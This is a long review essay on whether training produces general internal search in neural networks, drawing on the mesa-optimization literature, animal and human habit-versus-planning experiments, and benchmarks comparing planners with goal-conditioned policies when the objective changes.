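A network can contain a world model without ever using it to plan, so the theorems don't show what training builds. AI safety researchers have debated since 2019 whether gradient descent would produce internal search, and whether anyone could give that search a new goal. Most of their arguments concern general pressures on training, such as a preference for simple solutions or a limit on computing time.

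### Task diversity and compression

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out conditions under which training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that runs its own internal search. They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network, or the network can do it each time it runs. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network doesn't need a search there. In a varied environment, tuning has to cover many cases at once, while a search only has to handle the current one.

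Their model of this has $N$ instances of a task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits in total. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a search that contributes $x$ bits whenever the network runs, and divides the rest among the instances as tuning. Each instance then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

This is greatest when $f'(x) = N$, where one more bit of search would take $N$ bits of training. For example, suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $10x^2$.

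| Instances | Bits from tuning | Bits from search | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 499.5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 600 | 1.7 | 30 | 95% |

$N$ counts different instances, so an agent that switches every minute between the same two objectives still has an $N$ of two. Instances can also be situations under a single objective. Chess, for example, has an enormous number of positions, and Hubinger and colleagues attribute the success of search in chess and Go to that variety. Their model assumes that every instance needs a completely different policy, which favors search because, in practice, tuning for one instance often helps with others. They call it a toy model, and it also ignores the time the search takes to run.

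Their second argument doesn't depend on varied tasks. Suppose a network must get through one long maze with 1,000 two-way forks. A list of the turns takes 1,000 bits. If a program that solves any maze takes 600 bits (an invented figure), it is shorter than the list, and a training process that strongly favors short descriptions might find it from only one maze. With 500 forks, the list would be shorter. By this argument, training on a fixed objective could also produce search if the required policy is complicated but can be generated by a simple rule.

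Hubinger and colleagues discuss several other conditions:

| Condition | Effect on internal search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More likely | It can represent more algorithms |
| Memory that persists between steps | More likely | A long computation can continue from one step to the next |
| Penalty on running time | Less likely | Training gains more by working out heuristics in advance |
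| Planner that designers build in | Less likely | The network has less searching left to do |
| Training by small improvements | May prevent it | Part of a search algorithm may be useless without the rest |

### Searching for subgoals

Wentworth (2022) argues in *What’s General-Purpose Search* that training would favor an internal search that accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for it, over one with a single built-in goal that nobody could change. People can search this way, and one of his examples is a man whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

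Wentworth's main reason for expecting a general search is that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder can start by looking for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. Even a system with one final goal has many subgoals, and one search that takes the subgoal as an input is more compact than a separate search for each. Wentworth expects training to find compact policies because they leave more of the network's parameters free to vary. More settings of the parameters then produce the same policy, so training is more likely to reach one of them.

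An agent's subgoals can change many times in a single task even if its final goal never does, which would weaken the hypothesis that fixed objectives favor goal-specific heuristics. However, the subgoals all come from the same task, so a network that has only played chess may have a search that accepts many chess positions as targets but nothing outside chess.

Wentworth has also proposed using such a search for AI safety. Researchers would locate it inside a trained network, find where it receives its final goal, and replace that goal with one that people had chosen. Much of the later argument is about whether this could work.

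### The cost of running a search

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that the compression argument leaves out computing time. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for a list of ten items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is scarce, but gradient descent optimizes the use of a fixed amount of computation.

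Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If predicting and scoring one move took ten steps, looking five moves ahead would use all 50. The network might play better by using those steps to recognize good moves directly. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce something closer to a diffuse collection of heuristics than to a general search.

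He also doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions. He thinks it favors small weights, which is a different kind of simplicity. A commenter replied that training should still tend to lead to simple behaviors because more parameter settings produce them. Vendrov's counterexample is a network that is one large table of numbers, where a typical behavior has no description shorter than the table. The commenter's argument holds only if many different settings produce roughly the same behavior, and it isn't clear how far real networks meet that condition.

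The two sides agree on several points. Hubinger and colleagues, like Vendrov, expect limits on running time to discourage search. Both papers note that evolution has to compress the specification of a brain into a much smaller amount of DNA, while ordinary network training has no such pressure, so human planning is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce. Vendrov also makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving randomly generated mazes, where he thinks a network may well learn to search.

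*Searching for Search* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, raises a difficulty specific to transformers. Information in a transformer passes through each layer once, and the layers have different weights, so a network that evaluates positions five times in a row must learn five copies of the evaluation. This removes much of the saving in description length that was supposed to favor search. The limit applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can repeat the same computation many times.

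### Where the good plans come from

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepts that a network might compare some plans before acting, but he doubts that this comparison would account for most of the selection of the final plan. A network limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't examine $10^{100}$ plans, but it might examine ten, or even a million. Picking one plan out of $10^{100}$ takes about 332 bits of information, and picking the best of a million supplies only about 20 of them. The other 312 have to come from whatever proposed those million plans. If training shaped the proposals around the old goal, a network given a new goal could only choose among plans made for the old one.

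A commenter pointed out that the last few bits can still matter a lot. If the quality of proposed plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above. This holds for a new goal too, but the mean may be very low if the proposals were not made for that goal.

Shah and Wentworth found that they had been picturing different systems. Shah pictured a network that is one big search for a single goal. Since that search never receives any other goal, he saw no reason for training to keep its heuristics general. Wentworth pictured a network with a search routine that other parts call with many subgoals, and he wanted to replace only the outermost call's goal. Shah agreed that training could produce such a network and that his argument about efficiency didn't clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems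 to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role.

Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about whether a person's search could be retargeted. Wentworth thinks someone with full access to an adult's brain could do it, although the result would be very unlike a normal person. Shah expects this would fail. Wentworth concedes that most people spend most of their time acting on stored answers.

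### Stockfish and the price of separation

A commenter on Wentworth's proposal considers redirecting the chess engine Stockfish from winning games to keeping as many pawns as possible. Its search through sequences of moves would still work, but its heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win would not. Its endgame tables, which store the outcome under perfect play for positions with few pieces, would have to be recomputed from scratch. The commenter thinks that finding equally good heuristics for keeping pawns would probably take a separate learning process, and that the engine would be far weaker at its new goal until then.

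This is the same problem as the stale values in the example of chess players who try to get checkmated, but the commenter draws a broader conclusion. Because heuristics tend to multiply the speed of a search, a fully general algorithm may be unable to compete with a specialized one, and training that rewards performance will favor specialization. Wentworth largely agrees about narrow tasks, but replies that he worries most about systems that can do many different things, which specialized programs by definition cannot do.

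Millidge separates two meanings of orthogonality, that designers could build a capable agent for any goal and that an existing agent could switch between goals while running. His argument concerns the second. To switch freely, an agent has to keep its goal, world model and planner separate, which he thinks takes a lot of resources. The agent has to learn and store facts that only a later goal might require. It also has to plan at every decision, since an amortized policy would tie it to one goal, and forgo shortcuts that work only for its current goal. Millidge expects systems to fall at different points between full separation and full specialization, depending on their constraints. The future may contain many small specialized systems if generality takes a great deal of resources, or a few general ones if it takes little.

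Two of the earlier systems give a rough idea of how much speed or performance a system can lose by serving many goals. On the map of Europe, a customizable hierarchy still finds the fastest route, but takes about 27% longer to do so than a hierarchy built only for travel time. Meta Motivo's average return is about 28% lower than that of policies trained separately for each reward. Neither system keeps its goal, world model and planner fully separate, so these figures don't measure the effect of full separation.

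### Heuristics that work for a new goal

Wentworth's chief reply to the Stockfish example is that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. A person with very little free time should usually check the calendar first, whether they are planning a meeting, a vacation or a trip to the grocery store. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a long journey, where almost any destination involves booking a flight and getting to the airport. Some of Stockfish's knowledge may also be useful for other goals. A routine that notices undefended pieces would help a player who wanted to keep pawns. Sorting also partly supports Wentworth's point, although the Stockfish commenter uses it to show how badly general methods perform. The fast algorithm quicksort can sort by price, date or any other ordering because it exploits something that all orderings have in common.

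He also argues that a system can generate heuristics for a goal it has never had before. One way is to relax the problem by ignoring some of its constraints, then use the solution to this easier problem as a guide to the original. A route finder that ignores the need to stay on roads gets the straight-line distance to the destination. The search algorithm A* adds this distance to the length of the route so far and explores the most promising junction first. Suppose two roads each lead to a junction 10 km away, and the destination is 50 km from one junction and 65 km from the other in a straight line. A* starts with the first, at an estimated total of 60 km, and goes back to the second only if the route through the first turns out to be longer than 75 km. No road is shorter than a straight line, so A* finds the shortest route. The route finder can calculate the straight-line distance to any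 new destination from its coordinates.

Straight-line distance is a much less useful estimate for A* when a driver wants a scenic route. Suppose the driver counts each scenic kilometer as 0.2 and every other kilometer as 1. A plain road to the destination is 52 km long, so its weighted length is 52. A scenic coast road is 80 km long, so its weighted length is 16, and it passes through a village after 30 km. The village is 48 km from the destination in a straight line, so A* estimates the weighted length of the route through it as 6 + 48, or 54. Because 54 is more than 52, A* returns the plain road without searching past the village, even though the coast road's weighted length is less than a third of the plain road's.

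Relaxing the new problem fixes this. If the route finder ignores the roads and treats the whole landscape as scenic, the remaining cost from the village is at least 0.2 × 48, or 9.6. The estimated total cost through the village drops to 15.6, and A* finds the coast road. But the new heuristic is weaker because its estimate on plain roads is at most a fifth of the true cost, so the search has to examine more junctions. If scenic kilometers have zero cost, the estimate is always zero and A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which doesn't guide the search toward the destination.

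Relaxation can make up for part of what an agent loses when its goal changes, and how much depends on the goal. It also requires someone, or some part of the system, to identify which constraints to ignore. Wentworth takes relaxation as proof that general methods for producing heuristics exist, but their existence doesn't settle whether gradient descent would find one.

### What counts as search

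Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best, so a person who solves a problem by considering a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching. Wentworth means any process that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it, however it finds the plan. He thinks people mostly work with constraints and subproblems, and seldom list complete plans.

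| System | Evaluates many candidates | Accepts many goals |
|---|---|---|
| A* on a road map | Yes | Yes |
| Stockfish | Yes | No |
| Meta Motivo | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Only temperatures |

A commenter objected that Wentworth's definition covered every way of solving problems, even lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. The definition still seems to include Meta Motivo, which takes a reward function and returns a policy without simulating anything at run time. It also makes search retargetable by definition, so the claim that searching agents are easier to retarget becomes trivial. The claim is substantive only if search means something like Vendrov's comparison of candidates, and Stockfish shows that this kind of search alone doesn't guarantee easy retargeting.

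*Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* treats whether internal optimizers generalize better than other algorithms as a crux, because if they do, training on a broad task would favor them. It cites as evidence GPT-3, a language model that was trained only to predict the next word but picked up new tasks from a few examples. However, it is uncertain whether GPT-3 meets the definition of an optimizer.

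### Where the predictions differ

With the definitions set aside, the two sides still expect different things from experiments.

| Experiment | If training produced a general search | If it produced mostly goal-specific heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the final goal inside a trained network | The network pursues the new goal competently | It does badly until it retrains |
| Compare how the network handles different subgoals | One mechanism receives different targets | Each kind of subgoal has its own mechanism |
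| Train on one long maze and test on others | The network solves them | It fails |

Success in the maze experiment would be striking, but failure would count only slightly against Hubinger and colleagues, who say that training might find a general solver if the pressure for short descriptions is strong enough. Finding search in randomly generated mazes wouldn't settle much either, because Vendrov also expects it there. A task with many goals and many shortcuts would be more informative because the pressures toward search and toward heuristics would compete.

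A negative result can also come from looking for the wrong thing. *Searching for Search* warns that a network might search over constraints, such as the threats a chess plan must address, without ever representing a list of candidate moves. An experimenter who looked only for candidate moves would miss the search. Replacing the goal avoids this problem because it tests what the network can do, but a goal-conditioned policy would pass for any goal in its training family. The replacement therefore has to be a goal that training did not cover.

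## Experiments on animals and people whose rewards change

Psychologists changed the goals of trained rats long before anyone proposed replacing the goal inside a trained network. They teach a rat to work for a food, make the rat dislike that food, and test whether the rat still works to get it. Later experiments on people vary how rewards change and measure how much the participants plan in response.

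### Outcome devaluation

The standard test, outcome devaluation, has three stages. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter either lets the rat eat pellets until it is full or makes it nauseous after it eats them. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. The experimenter withholds the pellets because a rat acting from stored values could otherwise taste them, lower the stored value of pressing, and stop. Rats also press less when no food comes, so the experimenter needs a comparison group. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual one, which gets the same treatment with a food not used in training.

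A rat that plans predicts that pressing the lever leads to pellets it no longer wants, so it presses less. A rat acting from a stored policy presses as before, because nothing in the second stage involved the lever. Psychologists call the first behavior goal-directed and the second a habit.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati and colleagues, 2011) recounts Adams's finding that rats pressed less for the spoiled food after moderate training but kept pressing after extensive training, and reports that many later experiments replicated it. The result fits the break-even formula, in which a stored policy becomes worthwhile after enough decisions under one objective. It doesn't show that fixed objectives favor habit and changing ones favor planning, because both groups of rats had one fixed objective until the test.

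Some later results don't fit the pattern. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats trained for at least 100 sessions to press a lever for alcohol still pressed less if they had drunk alcohol beforehand. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found no significant effect of devaluation after two or eight training sessions, but a clear one after 16. Long repetition can't explain why the rats ignored devaluation after only two sessions.

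Variety in training also seems to matter. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which rats that could choose between two responses during training stayed goal-directed even after extensive practice. This is close to the hypothesis about changing objectives, but the rats had a choice of responses, and their rewards did not have to change.

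### A sudden appetite for salt

In most devaluation experiments, something the animal wanted becomes unpleasant. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) instead made something unpleasant become wanted, using a need their rats had never had. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater in its mouth. A second lever signaled sugar water and a third signaled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

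The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it, although the salt solution had always disgusted them. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change significantly. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, also before they had tasted the solution again.

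A stored value for the lever would have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt in their new state. The rats must have combined a stored prediction that the lever signals salt with their current need for salt. Combining the two takes only one step, so it is weak evidence of search through a sequence of actions. Pressing the lever also didn't produce the salt, so the experiment shows a change in what attracted the rats, not in how they planned to get something.

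The salt experiment does separate how new an objective is from how often objectives change. The rats had never lacked salt or practiced switching objectives, yet they adapted immediately. Wild animals often run short of salt, though, so evolution may have taken the place of practice. In that case, the need was new to each rat but was of a kind its species had long faced.

### Models of how the brain divides control

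Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that when an animal can both plan and act from stored values, its behavior is controlled by whichever system is less uncertain about its values. Early on, planning makes better use of scarce experience, because one observation of a reward can correct the estimated value of every route that leads to it. With long practice, the stored values become reliable, while planning still makes errors whenever it has to cut a long calculation short.

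Keramati and colleagues add the time that planning takes. In their model, the animal deliberates about an action only if the expected benefit of knowing its exact value exceeds the reward it could have earned in the meantime:

$$\text{VPI} > \bar R\,\tau.$$

Suppose a rat's stored value for pressing a lever is 1, but early in training the true value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The alternative is worth 0.8. Without knowing the true value, the rat would press and average 1. If it knew, it would press only when pressing is worth 1.5 and otherwise take the alternative, averaging 1.15. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore 0.15. If deliberation takes $\tau = 2$ seconds and the rat's average reward is $\bar R = 0.05$ per second, it forgoes $\bar R\tau = 0.1$ by deliberating. This is less than the VPI, so deliberation is worthwhile. After long training, the rat may know that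 pressing is worth between 0.9 and 1.1. Pressing is then always better than the alternative, so further information is worth nothing and the rat acts at once.

The rat judges the value of deliberating from its stored estimates, so if someone spoils the food away from the lever, a well-trained rat stays confident in its old value for pressing and has no reason to reconsider. A history of changing rewards would have left it less confident and more inclined to deliberate. Both models therefore support the hypothesis that changing objectives favor planning, at least within one animal's lifetime. Reproducing Adams's result is weaker support for the models than it looks, because researchers treat that result as a standard check on such models, as *A Sequential Sampling Approach* notes.

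### The two-step task

A devaluation test changes the reward once and then ends. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task with two choices in a row that measures planning in people continuously. The first choice is between two symbols. One leads to a second pair of symbols, X, 70% of the time and to a different pair, Y, 30% of the time. The other has the reverse odds. The person then picks a symbol from the pair they reach and may win a small reward. The chances of winning drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

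The unusual transitions distinguish planning from habit. Suppose someone picks the symbol that usually leads to X, but lands on Y by chance and wins a reward. An agent acting from stored values credits its first choice and repeats it, whereas a planner learns that Y is good and switches to the symbol that usually leads there.

| Last transition | Last outcome | Stored values favor | Planning favors |
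|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Win | Repeating | Repeating |
| Unusual | Win | Repeating | Switching |
| Usual | No win | Switching | Switching |
| Unusual | No win | Switching | Repeating |

People's choices show both influences. But planning adds little reward in the original task, so this mixture doesn't show that people balanced effort and reward well. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Kool, Cushman and Gershman attribute the small benefit to five features of such tasks, which make a planner's estimates of reward less accurate or its choices less important. For example, if the best symbol in X wins 60% of the time and the best in Y wins 50%, the first choice that favors X wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%, or 57% of the time, while the other wins 53%. Even someone who knew all the probabilities would gain only four wins in 100 rounds by making the better first choice. When Kool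 and colleagues revised the task so that planning earned more reward, people planned more without anyone telling them to.

Kool and colleagues also found that people planned more when the stakes were higher. People tend to rely on stored values when accuracy earns them little, according to *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*. In the rat example, making one decision worth five times as much raises the value of information from 0.15 to 0.75, while the reward lost during a two-second delay stays at about 0.1. If every reward rose fivefold permanently, the loss from the delay would also rise fivefold, and the model would predict no change.

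In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman report that people rely more on habit when planning is harder and the rewards for accuracy are the same. Held et al. (2025) conclude that people learn which method to use from the demands of their environment. A changing objective may therefore lead to more planning only if planning increases rewards enough to justify the effort.

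### Varying how fast rewards change

Simon and Daw (2011), in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, tested the effect of change most directly by varying two properties of the rewards. Volatility, $\sigma$, is how far the true reward drifts from one step to the next, and noise, $\varepsilon$, is how far each payout differs from the true reward at the time.

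Suppose that an action leads at random to one of two places whose rewards differ by $d$. A planner keeps a separate estimate for each place and averages them. An agent with a single stored value for the action sees its reward jump up and down depending on where it lands. It can't tell these jumps from real changes, so it has to average over many tries, and that makes it slow to notice when the rewards really do change. With the best possible learning rates, the variance of the error is

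$$U_{\text{plan}} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+4\varepsilon^2}+\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad U_{\text{stored}} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+d^2+4\varepsilon^2}+\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The learning rate is the weight given to the newest observation, so a rate of 1 means forgetting everything before it. For $d = 1$, the formulas give these results, with the typical error as the square root of $U$:

| Volatility | Noise | Best learning rate, planning | Best learning rate, stored value | Typical error, planning | Typical error, stored value |
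|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Planning has the greatest advantage when rewards change fairly often and each observation is reliable. Noisy observations remove most of that advantage because the planner also has to average them. Very fast change removes it too, because even the latest observation is soon out of date. This limit doesn't apply to a planner that is told the current rewards. Simon and Daw found the same overall pattern in simulations of randomly generated environments with eight states.

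They then tested 55 people and excluded from the analysis five who almost always pressed the same button. The screen showed the top of a disc with four pairs of squares around its edge. The person chose the left or right square, received up to five coins, and watched the disc turn to another pair. Each choice led to its usual next pair 70% of the time. Each person made 500 choices under one of 12 combinations of volatility and noise.

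To tell the two methods apart, Simon and Daw looked at which past rewards influenced each choice. Suppose pressing the left square at one pair usually leads to a second pair, but last time the disc jumped to a third, which paid five coins. A method that uses stored values credits the left square with those five coins, while a planner ignores them and uses the latest reward from the second pair. On average, the two methods used different rewards in 243 of the 500 choices.

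People relied substantially on stored values and, to a smaller but significant degree, on planning. Those whose rewards were more volatile relied significantly less on stored values and planned about as much as the others. Those with noisier rewards planned less, but their use of stored values did not differ significantly. Faster change thus shifted the balance toward planning, as the hypothesis predicts, but only because people relied less on stored values. The experiment divided 50 people among 12 combinations, or about four each, so it is limited evidence for a general rule. The rewards were always between zero and five coins in the same eight places, so the experiment tested frequent change but not new kinds of reward.

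### Trying to create habits in people

If keeping one objective for a long time favors stored policies, people should become less flexible with practice. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported this in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. After one day of training, people pressed less for a snack once they had eaten their fill of it, but after three days of training they kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to create habits by extending training, with two of the attempts closely following Tricomi's procedure.

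| People | Task | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| 43 | Press keys for coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
| 64 | Press keys for snacks | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| 51 | Press keys for snacks | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

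To devalue the shock, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. People then pressed the pedal for that wrist 74% less and the other pedal only 2% less. Longer training did not significantly change this flexibility in any of the five experiments. The group with 48 trials of noise avoidance showed a hint of an effect, but the group with 96 did not. In the last three experiments, the data favored a model with no effect of training on flexibility by about four to one.

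Other researchers got the same result and explained it differently. Pool and colleagues repeated the snack experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it inside a brain scanner, as Tricomi had done. Neither team found that longer training made people less flexible. But they noticed that most people in both training groups hardly adjusted to the devaluation, and suggested that the task creates habits so readily that one day of training is enough.

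Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may keep pressing out of boredom or to save food for later. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then told people that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their behavior: 40 of the 52 with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one day. More practice, if anything, made people more flexible. People who rated the devalued picture as more unpleasant also adjusted more, and a reanalysis of Pool's and Gera's data found a similar but weak relationship.

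A different test doesn't seem to solve the problem. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a procedure in which responding comes to prevent the reward instead of producing it, but this test also failed to detect habits.

Time pressure has been more successful at revealing habits. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, a 2025 study, people learned two sets of responses and had to switch between them. Those with extra practice on one set were biased toward it when they responded after about half a second to one second, but the bias had largely disappeared by about three seconds. Practice had apparently built a stored policy, which people could override if they had time. This agrees with the general idea in Keramati's model that delay is a disadvantage of planning. An untimed test can therefore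 miss a stale policy that would still cause mistakes when people are hurried.

Even if overtraining made behavior inflexible, the cause would be uncertain in any one person. De Wit and colleagues point out that people may keep working for a devalued reward because of a strong habit or weak planning, and that the devaluation test alone can't distinguish the two. Laboratory training may also be too short to form habits, which took 66 days on average in a diary study they cite.

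### Changed rewards, changed routes and reused solutions

People who adjust immediately to a new reward might be searching, or they might be using a successor representation, which stores predictions of where their choices lead. Experimenters can distinguish the two by changing where the choices lead instead of the reward.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of this test. People first learn two sequences of three pictures. Suppose that A1, A2 and A3 lead to 10 points, and B1, B2 and B3 lead to 1 point. They then see only the ends of the sequences, starting from A2 and B2, with one of two changes:

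- the rewards swap, so A3 now gives 1 point and B3 gives 10;
- the routes swap, so A2 now leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3, while each last picture keeps its reward.

Finally, they choose between starting at A1 and starting at B1. In both cases B1 is now the better choice, but they have not seen either starting picture since the change.

| Method | After the rewards swap | After the routes swap |
|---|---|---|
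| Stored values | A1 (wrong) | A1 (wrong) |
| Stored predictions of visits | B1 (right) | A1 (wrong) |
| Search with an updated world model | B1 (right) | B1 (right) |

Stored predictions fail after the routes swap because the entry for A1 still leads to A3. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people have difficulty with changed transitions, and it describes their behavior as not fully goal-directed. If people always searched with a correct model, they should adapt to changed transitions as easily as to changed rewards. Some of the flexibility attributed to planning in devaluation tests may therefore come from stored predictions, which makes those tests weaker evidence for search than they first appear.

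Passing both versions wouldn't prove that someone searches at the moment of choice, either. After seeing the changed endings, a person could mentally replay the full sequences and update the stored values of A1 and B1, then choose by looking them up. This background planning would lead to the same final choice. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* makes the related point that, in brains, a simple learning rule that usually produces inflexible values can produce choices that look planned if its inputs describe likely future states instead of only the present one. Choices alone often can't distinguish these possibilities, but response times and brain recordings can help.

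When people face a series of different objectives, they also seem to reuse whole solutions. Tomov and colleagues (2021) studied people who did many tasks in the same environment, with rewards that changed from task to task. According to *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, people tend to solve new tasks with solutions from earlier ones, and generalized policy improvement, the rule for choosing among stored policies, predicts their behavior. To distinguish this from full planning, an experimenter can set a new objective whose best route isn't part of any earlier solution, because someone reusing old solutions could miss that route.

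These results count against the strong version of the hypothesis, that changing objectives lead to search. The people in these experiments repeatedly faced new objectives and still appeared to rely on stored solutions, which work well as long as new tasks resemble old ones.

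## Benchmark comparisons of planners and policies given a new objective

Researchers have to infer from a person's choices whether that person is planning or reusing a stored solution, but they can build an artificial agent of each kind, train both on the same data and then change the objective. Few studies have done exactly this. Most tests of planners move the goal or alter the surroundings but keep the same kind of task.

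### One planner and five policy-learning methods

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained six methods on 23 datasets of recorded movement that contained no rewards, in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. In the simpler of their two environments, a dot moves around a 64-by-64-pixel map of two rooms separated by a wall with one door. The dot must reach a random point in the other room within 200 steps.

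The planner, PLDM, uses a learned encoder to turn a picture of the map into a list of numbers, and a learned predictor to estimate how an action changes those numbers. It samples 500 sequences of actions, predicts where each leads, and favors those whose predicted numbers are closest to the goal picture's. It then carries out one action and plans again. Of the five other methods, four learn goal-conditioned policies. The fifth, HILP, learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction within that representation.

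| Method | Success with good data | Success when no recording passes through the door |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC (goal-conditioned) | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| CRL (goal-conditioned) | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCIQL (goal-conditioned) | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| HIQL (goal-conditioned) | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With 3 million steps of good data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a policy can benefit from good routes in the recordings, while the planner's model only learns how the dot moves. But the planner did better than the others when data was scarce, succeeding almost half the time after training on a few thousand steps.

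The last column tests whether a method can combine pieces of experience. The goal-conditioned policies were trained only on goals in the room they were already in, so a goal in the other room was unfamiliar. The planner did somewhat better, but HILP succeeded every time without search. So an agent can connect separate experiences through a well-organized representation as well as through planning.

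### From reaching a point to avoiding a pursuer

Sobal and colleagues then changed the objective from reaching a location to evading a pursuer that takes the shortest path to the dot. The dot has to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. They used the models trained on good data, without further training.

To reach a goal, the planner minimizes the cost

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert z_g - \hat z_t \rVert,$$

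where $z_g$ is the encoded goal, $\hat z_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ actions, and $H$ is the horizon. To avoid the pursuer, it uses the pursuer's state as the goal and minimizes $-C$ instead. Suppose the dot is at position 5 in a corridor, the pursuer is at 3, and the planner looks one step ahead. Moving left would put the dot at 4, with a cost of 1, and moving right would put it at 6, with a cost of 3. The original planner goes left. After the change of sign, the costs are −1 and −3, so it goes right.

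HILP can make a similar switch by reversing the direction in which its policy moves. The four goal-conditioned policies accept only places to reach as goals, so Sobal and colleagues left them out. The planner escaped more often than HILP and stayed farther from the pursuer.

This result supports the claim that planners are easier to retarget, but the test is narrow. The new objective uses the same distance as the old one, so the planner needed no new reward model. An instruction to move slowly or stay off part of the floor would have required a new formula, and perhaps information the encoder had discarded. The comparison also included only one alternative to the planner. A simple rule that repeatedly chose goals far from the pursuer might have let the goal-conditioned policies escape too, and forward-backward representations can express avoidance directly.

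Escaping may also suit a planner with a short horizon, because a few steps of lookahead are often enough to get away from something nearby, whereas the longest trips between the rooms take about 90 steps. Each plan assumes the pursuer is standing still, and the planner corrects for this by replanning at every step. In the corridor, the planner would keep running until it reached the end, where a faster pursuer would catch it.

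The pursuer's movement also changes the state to avoid at every step. Both methods handled this without retraining because each takes the pursuer's current state as an input. The change that excluded the other four policies happened only once, when the objective switched from reaching a state to avoiding one.

### New layouts and altered dynamics

The planner's clearest success came in a test that changed the maze layout rather than the objective. Sobal and colleagues trained the six methods on random movements through 5, 10, 20 or 40 small mazes, then tested whether they could reach goals in mazes with different walls. Only the planner succeeded reliably, and it did so even after training on just five mazes. When training and testing used the same maze, all six methods succeeded at least 97% of the time, so the new walls caused the failures.

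A stored route is wrong in a new maze, but the rule that walls block movement still holds. The planner's predictor was a convolutional network, which applies the same calculation at every place on the map. This may have helped it predict the effect of walls in new positions. The result shows that a world model can carry over to new surroundings, but not how the planner would perform under a new reward.

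Search had helped MuZero much less in unfamiliar Pacman mazes, where, unlike Sobal's planner, it relied on a stored policy and values, which had been trained on other mazes. When MuZero searched with its own learned model, Hamrick and colleagues found only slight gains up to about 125 simulated steps per move, and performance fell sharply beyond that. They note that when an agent combines search with a stored policy and values, search struggles if the policy and values fail to generalize, but the agent may not need search if they do generalize.

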